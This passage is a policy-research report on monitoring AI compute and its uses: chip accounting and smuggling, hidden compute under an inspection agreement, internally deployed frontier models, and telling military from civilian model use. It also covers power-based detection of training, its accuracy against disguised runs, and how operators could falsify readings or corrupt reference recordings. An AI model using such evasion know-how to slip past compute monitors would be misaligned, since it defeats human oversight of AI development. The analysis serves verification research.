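Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, start from a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Far fewer chips have a known location. The sites Epoch AI has identified hold about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites, so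 nobody has tried to locate most of the other 85%.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because it is ten times the size of the site they already consider difficult to conceal. Chip accounts are more useful for putting an upper limit on the total a state could have spread over many small sites, each below the satellite threshold. The accounts are less reliable for chips a state makes in its own factories, unless it allows foreign inspectors in.

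### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the accounts. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China, about 3% of the world's stock, and comparable to what xAI had at the time.

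Epoch AI measured the flow of diverted chips at both ends. On the export side, it listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had left legitimate channels. These cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, according to press reports, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia later catalogued at its data centres. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

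Epoch AI estimated total smuggling from reported cases by discounting allegations that might be false and allowing for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about 25% of diversion is detected, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate for this side is about 700,000 chips.

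The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on quantities that smugglers try to keep secret. Epoch AI says it cannot confidently choose between a detection rate of 10% and one of 80%, which imply very different totals. The final range is also narrower than either result's range, partly because Epoch AI averaged the two. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the publication ChinaTalk are similar but not independent, because Epoch AI took part of its dealer model from the think tank's work and ChinaTalk also built on that work.

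Smuggled chips can be traded openly in China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise them online. Reporters have found typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. An electrical appliance maker placed a $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. Most of these chips are probably doing commercial work in ordinary data centres. Smuggling still helps a state hide computing power, because the manufacturer's records don't show where the chips ended up. A state that collected 15% of the median estimate would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents that could not be traced to it through foreign sales records, but it would still need somewhere to house them.

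### How much could survive an inspection agreement?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and open their data centres to each other's auditors. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. The estimate comes from the group's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Plan A*.

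This estimate assumes that the agreement exists and that the United States carries out its part competently, so it does not apply to what China could hide today. Under the plan, the two governments control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them into audited sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the project, says this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Without such an agreement, no auditor would be entitled to ask where a missing chip had gone. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because the United States might well have suspicious evidence that fell short of proof.

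The AI Futures Project's lower range calls for caution because it depends on much stricter control of chips than the United States achieved in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equal to about 3% of the world's stock into China, more than twice the upper end of that range. The two figures measure different things, since the smuggled chips went to many buyers and not to one secret project.

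The team says that it remains substantially uncertain, that many members had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing, and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

Even the upper end of the range is much less computing power than open programmes would have. Epoch AI's 3% figure implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A hidden share of 0.1% to 1.4% would have been between 22,000 and about 310,000, when OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the research compute would take six times as long to go through a period of AI-driven acceleration, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relation holds at other ratios, the hidden project would take between about four and thirty times as long as a company of OpenAI's size. In an interview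 summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones.

This comparison is the right one if the danger is that a hidden project overtakes everyone else. It is less reassuring if the danger is a capability that needs a fixed amount of compute, such as a model good enough to break into a rival's networks. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That figure falls within the AI Futures Project's percentage range only if the world's stock has grown to more than 100 million by the time of the agreement. The hidden project would then have a tiny share of the world's compute, but nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

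The plan would let open programmes add chips but restrict new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to a hidden project. A reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the restricted algorithms. If it rediscovered them, or if ordinary algorithmic progress continued, each hidden chip would become more useful, and an amount of compute that was harmless when the agreement began might not stay harmless.

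### Chips that nobody needs to hide

A state has to hide chips only if it wants a separate, secret site. A software-driven breakout could run on publicly known commercial data centres. A project using 100,000 H100-equivalents would occupy less than 6% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's.

Military organisations already have access to such sites. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a study by the business intelligence company Strider, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and found that 88 of them had documented ties to the armed forces or the defence industry. According to C4ADS, a subsidiary of the state-owned company China Telecom runs at least four data centres in Xinjiang, and its customers include designated military or intelligence agencies. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which current US rules generally allow. Epoch AI's smuggling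 estimate excludes this rented computing power.

In all these cases, an outsider could know where the building is and how many chips it holds and still miss the breakout. Epoch AI says of its own maps that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

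## How far ahead can models be that are used only inside their developer?

An outsider who knows which company uses a data centre still doesn't know how good that company's best model is, and photographs of the data centre won't reveal a model the company hasn't released. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. It began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, its staff had already set a more capable model to work on unsolved problems in mathematics.

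Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, is common. Acharya and Delaney write in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their developer before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues say developers will probably keep a growing number of systems, especially the most capable, for internal use only, possibly for the systems' whole working lives.

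### Why developers hold models back

Part of the delay before release is routine. According to *Under the Radar*, a 2026 policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, staff need weeks to teach a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run.

Safety and security concerns can add to this gap. Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, which would help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

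Competition gives developers another reason to keep models to themselves. Google's engineers use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data, and Acharya and Delaney ask why a developer would sell its rivals a tool that speeds up its own research. They expect this incentive to grow as models get better at technical work.

Governments can also intervene. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users. The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. OpenAI released Sol after a delay for government consultations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the word "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing these consultations.

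Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is still testing a model for safety or reserving it for the armed forces. A late launch is therefore an ambiguous sign, and outsiders notice it only if they knew a launch was due.

### Three models from 2026

The table shows how long developers worked with three models internally before giving customers or partners access. "Outside access" includes access for a few selected organisations but not for outside testers who evaluate a model before its release.

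| Model | Earliest dated internal work | Official disclosure | Outside access | Gap before outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | 7 April, selected partners only | 1.4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 20 July | 1 August | 3 September, selected organisations first | At least 1.5 months |
| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | 1 September | 8 September | None by 6 October | At least 1.2 months |

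The date for Mythos Preview is the most reliable because it comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's public account of the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, then opened an early version to staff. The start of the gap is still slightly arbitrary because partners received a later version. The general public waited longer than partners did. Fable 5, a restricted relative of Mythos 5, was available by 12 June, about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

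The date when OpenAI began using Astra internally is less certain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes experiments on Astra-class models from 20 July, when the company was restricting its training systems after a security incident. Training must have begun earlier, but staff may not have been able to use the model at that stage. The first clear evidence of use came on 1 August, when the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that OpenAI had credited ten mathematical results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Willison (2026) was linking to OpenAI's own announcement, so the company disclosed the earliest public evidence voluntarily.

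OpenAI has not named the third model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company describing it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI began using it on 1 September, and within five days it had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI was still training the model during this work and switched its agents to a newer version partway through. In October the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the model but had still not released the model itself, so the gap was still growing.

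### From months to military advantage

The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The institute does not explain how it reached that figure, but the figure fits the table reasonably well. Some earlier gaps were longer. For example, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

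At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, two months is a modest lead. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a two-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, and if it grows tenfold a year, about 1.5 times. At sixfold a year, a developer would need a lead of about 15 months to match a tenfold increase in compute. The gap between internal and public models also overstates the lead over rivals, because rivals have unreleased models too.

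But calendar time can understate a gap if a new model is an unusually large step forward. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend. A few weeks with such a model could matter a great deal to a cyber unit if the other side's defenders did not have it.

Some gap may remain even after a model is released. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of its models without safeguards, and OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. A customer and an employee may therefore be using the same weights with different restrictions. An analyst who tests only the public version would underestimate what the developer, or a government working with it, can do.

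The commercial record is also a poor guide to the longest gap a state could maintain. Companies release models partly to earn money and attract customers. A government that paid for a secret model would need neither, and could keep it hidden for as long as it remained useful and did not leak.

### AI as a researcher inside the laboratory

A model that its developer never sells can still extend the developer's lead by helping to build the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI.

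Anthropic's index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any errors they made in deciding what counts as leading would carry over into the index.

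OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI agent. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

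Running time is a weak measure of research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In the last six months of OpenAI's data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown, which could account for some of the increase.

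OpenAI also measured its success rates itself. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high.

There is also evidence that heavy use of AI does not necessarily make progress much faster. Anthropic reports that its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as on average before 2025. Yet in April it attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not meet its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. The index's rise to 26% came later, so the April judgement may no longer hold. But AI can do a large share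 of the work without making progress much faster, because the remaining human tasks can still limit the pace.

### What would outsiders have known otherwise?

Almost none of these dates or figures would be public without the companies' statements. Some outsiders knew about Mythos Preview before its disclosure because Anthropic gave it to external testers, including government organisations, but a foreign government had no such access.

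OpenAI's mathematical announcements also gave clues. OpenAI reported using an internal model on a set of research problems in February 2026 (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points, and later confirmed in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model was unreleased. An attentive reader could have inferred, months before Astra, that OpenAI had a model better than its public products.

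These clues are selective. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems its model had failed to solve, so readers could not work out how reliable the model was. Companies also have commercial reasons to publicise a mathematical breakthrough, whereas a military programme would not.

Power use would have revealed very little about a major change in what OpenAI was training. On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it tightened security. In the following week, the computing it devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Its teams moved other work onto the freed chips, which raised the computing for other models by 17.2% and offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total computing for such work fell by only about 2%, so even a perfect measurement of the chips' total activity would have missed the change.

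Outsiders would struggle to spot inference even when thousands of agents work at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents in its Navier–Stokes effort. If each had occupied ten H100-equivalents continuously, a deliberately high assumption, together they would have needed 100,000, or less than 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Customer demand can easily vary by that much, and an outsider could not separate the agents' work from ordinary chatbot traffic. A smaller effort could need far less hardware, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few.

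A developer's spending is no more revealing. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. An organisation of 1,000 researchers averaging $2,000 each a day would use about $730 million worth a year. That would be a conspicuous bill if the organisation bought the service from another company, but if it runs its own model on its own chips, there is no sale to record, and the cost is mixed in with the electricity and hardware it also needs for customers.

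Hiring could be a better clue to a new secret programme than to secret work at an existing laboratory. Barnett suggests that few people can push the most advanced models forward, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. But a company that keeps its latest model to itself already employs the people who built it. If AI takes over more of the research, fewer specialists will have to move, and hiring will become a weaker clue.

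### Who has to be told?

Most disclosure rules take effect when a company offers a model to others. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined the US and EU rules of 2025 and found that unclear scope could let internal systems escape them. They also criticise rules that check compliance only once. Stix and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025, after reviewing over 20 passed and proposed legal texts. They argued that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of these texts, and that some explicitly included internal use.

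California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering these models. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer could keep a model in-house for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and release it before the next summary was due. The summaries are confidential, and a developer does not have to publish a report on a new model until it makes the model available to others.

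New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to have applied to any of the three models in the table. It will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but a secret model that works as intended may never cause one. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report before they place certain powerful models on the European market, but they may never place an internal model there.

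The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which it can test a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute objects that this access applies only to models planned for outside use. The order also mentions talks about models under development, but the institute considers it unclear whether they include testing. It also says the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

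Stronger disclosure rules would help a government understand its own companies, but would do much less to inform rival governments. A confidential report to Californian officials gives Beijing no information, and a US disclosure law would hardly apply to a model that a Chinese company uses only inside China. Publishing the reports would inform rivals, but they might also learn which models are worth stealing.

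### What is known about China?

Chinese developers have often revealed their progress by publishing it, as DeepSeek did with R1, but it is unknown when DeepSeek's staff first used that model. Even a leading developer may misjudge a competitor's progress. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI, before releasing its first reasoning model, told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead. OpenAI could only guess how good DeepSeek's unreleased model was, and DeepSeek previewed R1 about two months after OpenAI's own preview.

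Openness could also end once a model becomes militarily valuable. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a summer 2026 article, describes three ways Beijing might respond when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos. The company might release it freely, or the state might give ministries and major companies access first. In the third, the state lets only the laboratory and government ministries use the full model, including for defence, and the public gets a deliberately weakened version.

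In that scenario, rumours of an agreement reach the press, but outsiders have no proof that the company has built anything exceptional. The company keeps publishing research and selling consumer models. Other developers give it some of their computing power, and its researchers must surrender their passports before they work for the state. The strongest outside evidence comes only after the government starts using the model, when less well-defended countries suffer more cyberattacks.

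ChinaTalk's writers disagree about how likely this is. Three put it at 10%, 15% and 20%, while a fourth, Irene Zhang, puts it at 45% and considers it the most likely outcome. The sceptics point out that private companies have produced China's best models, that Beijing has reasons to want them widely used, and that the developer Moonshot had just openly released its powerful Kimi K3 model without apparent official scrutiny. Zhang gives more weight to China's history of secret strategic projects and its preference for controlling risks before they spread. These are informed guesses about a future model and don't show that such a programme exists.

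Zhang also argues that a secret model could be easier to hide than a mine or factory, because nobody has a reliable estimate of China's computing power, and a secret system could run among many commercial ones. Staffing it secretly would be harder, because China has few leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked or studied abroad. In her scenario, the state therefore partly absorbs an existing company instead of building a secret laboratory.

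## Can an outsider tell military from civilian use of the same model?

Even if a foreign government found out how good a company's best internal model was, it would still need to know whether anyone was using the model for military work. Most technologies have both military and civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit some of them and failed to limit others. In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the difference to two properties of the technology itself.

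### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military version differs in appearance, development or deployment, and on how long it takes to convert the civilian version. A battleship, for example, has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Aircraft are highly integrated, while nuclear technology is not.

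When military and civilian uses look alike (low distinguishability), inspectors have to look closely to tell what a facility is for. If the technology is also widespread in the armed forces and the economy (high integration), a close inspection exposes weapons and trade secrets unrelated to the agreement. States can often cope with one of these problems. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but governments let inspectors in because a nuclear plant reveals little about their other forces. Ships are everywhere, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because intelligence services could recognise a warship.

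A technology with low distinguishability and high integration has both problems. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so a ban would have required inspections. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information such inspections disclosed could create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of negotiations between 1978 and 1989 failed.

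The article covers 24 weapons technologies, some of them more than once because their properties changed over time. Five cases fall in the dead zone, and only one of them, biological weapons, led to an agreement, which has no verification measures. The pattern fits the theory, but five cases are few, and motor vehicles are weak evidence about monitoring because the data set records no attempt at an agreement on them. Politics matters too, since talks on verifying the biological weapons ban also ran into disputes over biodefence and export controls, according to an essay in War on the Rocks.

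### Do general-purpose models fit?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and think efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. This prediction comes from their theory, not their data. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, partly because states gain little from limiting them, and much of AI fits that description.

A general-purpose model scores low on most measures of distinguishability. The military and civilian copies may have identical weights, and developers train them in the same way, at least until someone fine-tunes a copy by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A user can switch from civilian to military work by typing a different question, although connecting the model to military systems takes longer. Integration is also very high, since one model can serve banks, hospitals and ministries, and another copy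 of the weights costs almost nothing. An inspector who read users' prompts to look for military work would also see every other customer's business.

Deployment offers a more promising way to tell the two uses apart, as the history of long-range rockets suggests. In 1962 US intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch facilities but struggled to separate the space programme from the missile programme, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. A proposed missile freeze failed largely for this reason. By the early 1970s US analysts could easily tell the two apart, because the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe find that better satellites had little to do with this change. If armed forces run their AI models in separate places and on separate systems,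 military and civilian AI could likewise become somewhat easier to distinguish.

### Two sessions on the same servers

An accounting firm and a defence ministry could rent the same model on the same servers. A clerk at the firm could upload invoices and ask for a summary, while an analyst at the ministry could use the model to plan a strike. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes demonstrations of similar planning by Palantir, a US defence software company. In one, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity, and the analyst asks the model which unit it might be. The model suggests an armoured battalion and later offers options including an airstrike, artillery and a ground team. Once a plan is chosen, the software works out routes for the troops and assigns jamming equipment.

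| What differs | Accounting firm | Defence ministry | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Requests for totals and summaries | Questions about enemy units and ways to attack them | Nothing directly, because encryption hides the text |
| Data | Invoices and ledgers | Radar alerts, satellite images, unit positions | Nothing directly |
| Connected systems | Accounting software | Intelligence databases, drones, a commander's approval screen | Sometimes a contract or a sales demonstration |
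| Users | Clerks | Analysts and commanders | Sometimes job adverts or training courses |
| Network | Public internet | The same, or a classified network | Perhaps that the network exists, but rarely what runs on it |

The building, chips and weights are the same in both cases, and the chips do nearly the same work. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each piece of text, whatever the text is about. Suppose each session reads 10,000 pieces of text and writes 1,000, using a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion active weights:

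2 × 37 × 10^9 × 11,000 ≈ 8 × 10^14 operations

One H100 running at its rated speed could do that in less than a second. An outsider could not tell the two sessions apart from the site's heat or power use.

Network traffic reveals slightly more. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets that carry them. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that use these patterns to recognise whether a chatbot conversation is about a chosen sensitive topic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that the category of a prompt affects response timing even when the model stays the same. An eavesdropper could therefore learn something about a session's purpose without reading it. But this requires observing the connection between the user and the service, which would be much harder for a foreign government to do on a classified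 network.

### What power measurements can reveal

Workload classification means using physical or network measurements to infer what kind of work a chip is doing, usually whether it is training a model or running one. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the measurements could come from the AI chips or from other equipment, such as network switches.

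The method works because training includes steps that inference lacks. After the model processes a batch of data, the chips work backwards through the model to calculate corrections, then update the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that the update is the easiest step to recognise, because it produces a brief, deep dip in power. In a large cluster, the chips also pause to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

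Three other papers tested the idea in different places. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for an entire site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared a chip's current with earlier recordings of the work its operator had declared.

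| Study | Where the sensor sits | Tested on | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy across all runs | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Around one chip's power cables | 930 five-second recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
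| Kimpson | Around one chip's power cables | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At the site's power supply | Simulated data | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute periods detected, 87% of day-long runs |

These results are strong evidence that outsiders with the right access can detect training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work, a likelihood ratio of about 32, before they added disguised runs. But an operator who controls the software could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevents it. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem but requires physical access to the machine. The site-wide meter would be the least intrusive, but nobody has tested it on a real data centre. Kimpson's check can miss hidden training without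 raising an alarm if the operator corrupts the original recordings, and he did not test it against an operator who adapts a disguise to the detector.

None of the four methods reveals what the work is for. Summarising invoices and planning a strike are both inference, so a classifier gives them the same label. If the operator had declared inference, both sessions would match the declaration under Kimpson's check. Detecting training doesn't reveal the purpose either, because fine-tuning a model on drone footage involves the same steps as fine-tuning it on medical scans. The likelihood ratio for military versus civilian use therefore stays close to 1, however accurate the sensor is.

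Part of this limit is deliberate. Rahman and Tajdari chose signals that don't expose the model's weights or training data, which makes monitoring easier for a company to accept. Their approach reduces the risk of disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe describe, but it doesn't make military use easier to distinguish from civilian use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes techniques that would let customers prove specific facts about their work without showing their data or code. These techniques need the customer's cooperation, and proof that a given model ran on a given day would not show how anyone used its answers.

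### Procurement notices in China

Much of the public evidence of military use comes from paperwork. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their purchasing notices, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used them for two large studies.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and used public information to investigate the 338 that had won two or more. State-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA were the leading winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 reported no state ownership, so a company's ownership is a poor guide to whether it works for the military.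 The detailed analysis leaves out the 78% of winners that received only one contract.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the second study, covers an earlier step in purchasing. It examines thousands of requests for proposals that PLA units issued in the same two years to describe what they wanted to buy, and concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The Decoder summarises a related article by the three researchers in *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, and mentions uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

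The Decoder describes the PLA as testing these systems, but a request for a system shows only that a unit wanted one. A contract award is better evidence because a supplier has agreed to deliver the product, though it may still arrive late or fail to work.

Some procurement notices name a commercial model. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents within six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. In April 2026, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* described one request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a cluster of uncrewed vehicles. The buyers published these plans themselves, possibly before the products existed, so such a notice can give early warning. Unlike a power meter reading, it also identifies both the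 model and the military purpose.

According to the Jamestown Foundation, the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. Dozens of them mentioned DeepSeek, which is about one in 90,000 if "dozens" means 50. A keyword search can find those, but it would miss a unit that asked for "a large language model" without naming one. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so a unit could download one without a contract and without DeepSeek's knowledge.

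Published contracts may also omit the most sensitive work. The notices are good evidence that the PLA wants AI for command and targeting. But if no notice mentioned an AI system for attacking foreign networks, that would be only weak evidence that the PLA didn't have one.

### Claude in US operations

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would build Anthropic's Claude into software for US intelligence and defence agencies, but the companies gave few details. After the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, *Pentagon razvija novi sustav koji bi mogao promijeniti način vođenja ratova*, a Croatian article in Večernji list based on Wired's reporting, noted that the companies still had not explained exactly which Pentagon systems ran Claude.

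More became public through a dispute in late February 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the government unrestricted access to Claude, saying nobody should use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration announced that it would ban the company from government systems hours before the bombing of Iran began. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses classified intelligence. Maven suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

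Outsiders had known about the partnership for about 15 months before the press described its role in a war, even though more than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by May 2025. The reports also leave Claude's contribution unclear, because they mostly describe what Maven did as a whole, and Maven also relies on other software, including programs that recognise vehicles in satellite images.

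Satellites and power meters would have been little help, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the 1,000 targets had required 1,000 sessions like the one described earlier, the million sessions would have taken about 8 × 10^20 operations. Fewer than 100 H100s, which would fit in one container, could do this in a day even at 10% of their rated speed. Anthropic has not published Claude's size, but a model ten times larger than assumed here would still need fewer than 1,000 H100s, which draw about as much power as a hotel or supermarket.

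Anthropic then filed two lawsuits over the dispute, and according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, a federal judge called the Pentagon's treatment of the company retaliation. In October, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Palantir's chief technology officer had said Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon, without any effect on operations. If he is right, the US military replaced a model it had used in wartime, and the public found out from an executive's remark. Palantir has a commercial interest in making the change sound easy, and an outsider has no simple way to check his claim.

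### What does separate the two uses

The clearest outward sign of military use is a model's deployment on a classified military network, which does not serve the public. Contracts or company announcements may reveal such a deployment. But it identifies the customer more reliably than the purpose, because armed forces may also use the model for routine office work, such as summarising invoices.

A contract can be more specific, as the request for a DeepSeek-enabled command system shows. Military data would also be strong evidence, since a model that receives live radar tracks or was fine-tuned on images of a rival's vehicles is probably doing military work, whoever owns the servers. But an outsider would usually need a leak or an inside source to learn about the data.

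The clearest sign of military use is a link between the model and sensors or weapons, since an accounting firm has no reason to connect its model to a reconnaissance drone or an artillery unit. Outsiders may not be able to see the software connection, but they can more easily observe the people and equipment using it once units start to train with it.

The signs that outsiders can see most easily, such as buildings, chips and power use, are ambiguous because they fit both military and civilian use. Encryption or classification usually hides the signs that would settle the question, so those signs are weak.

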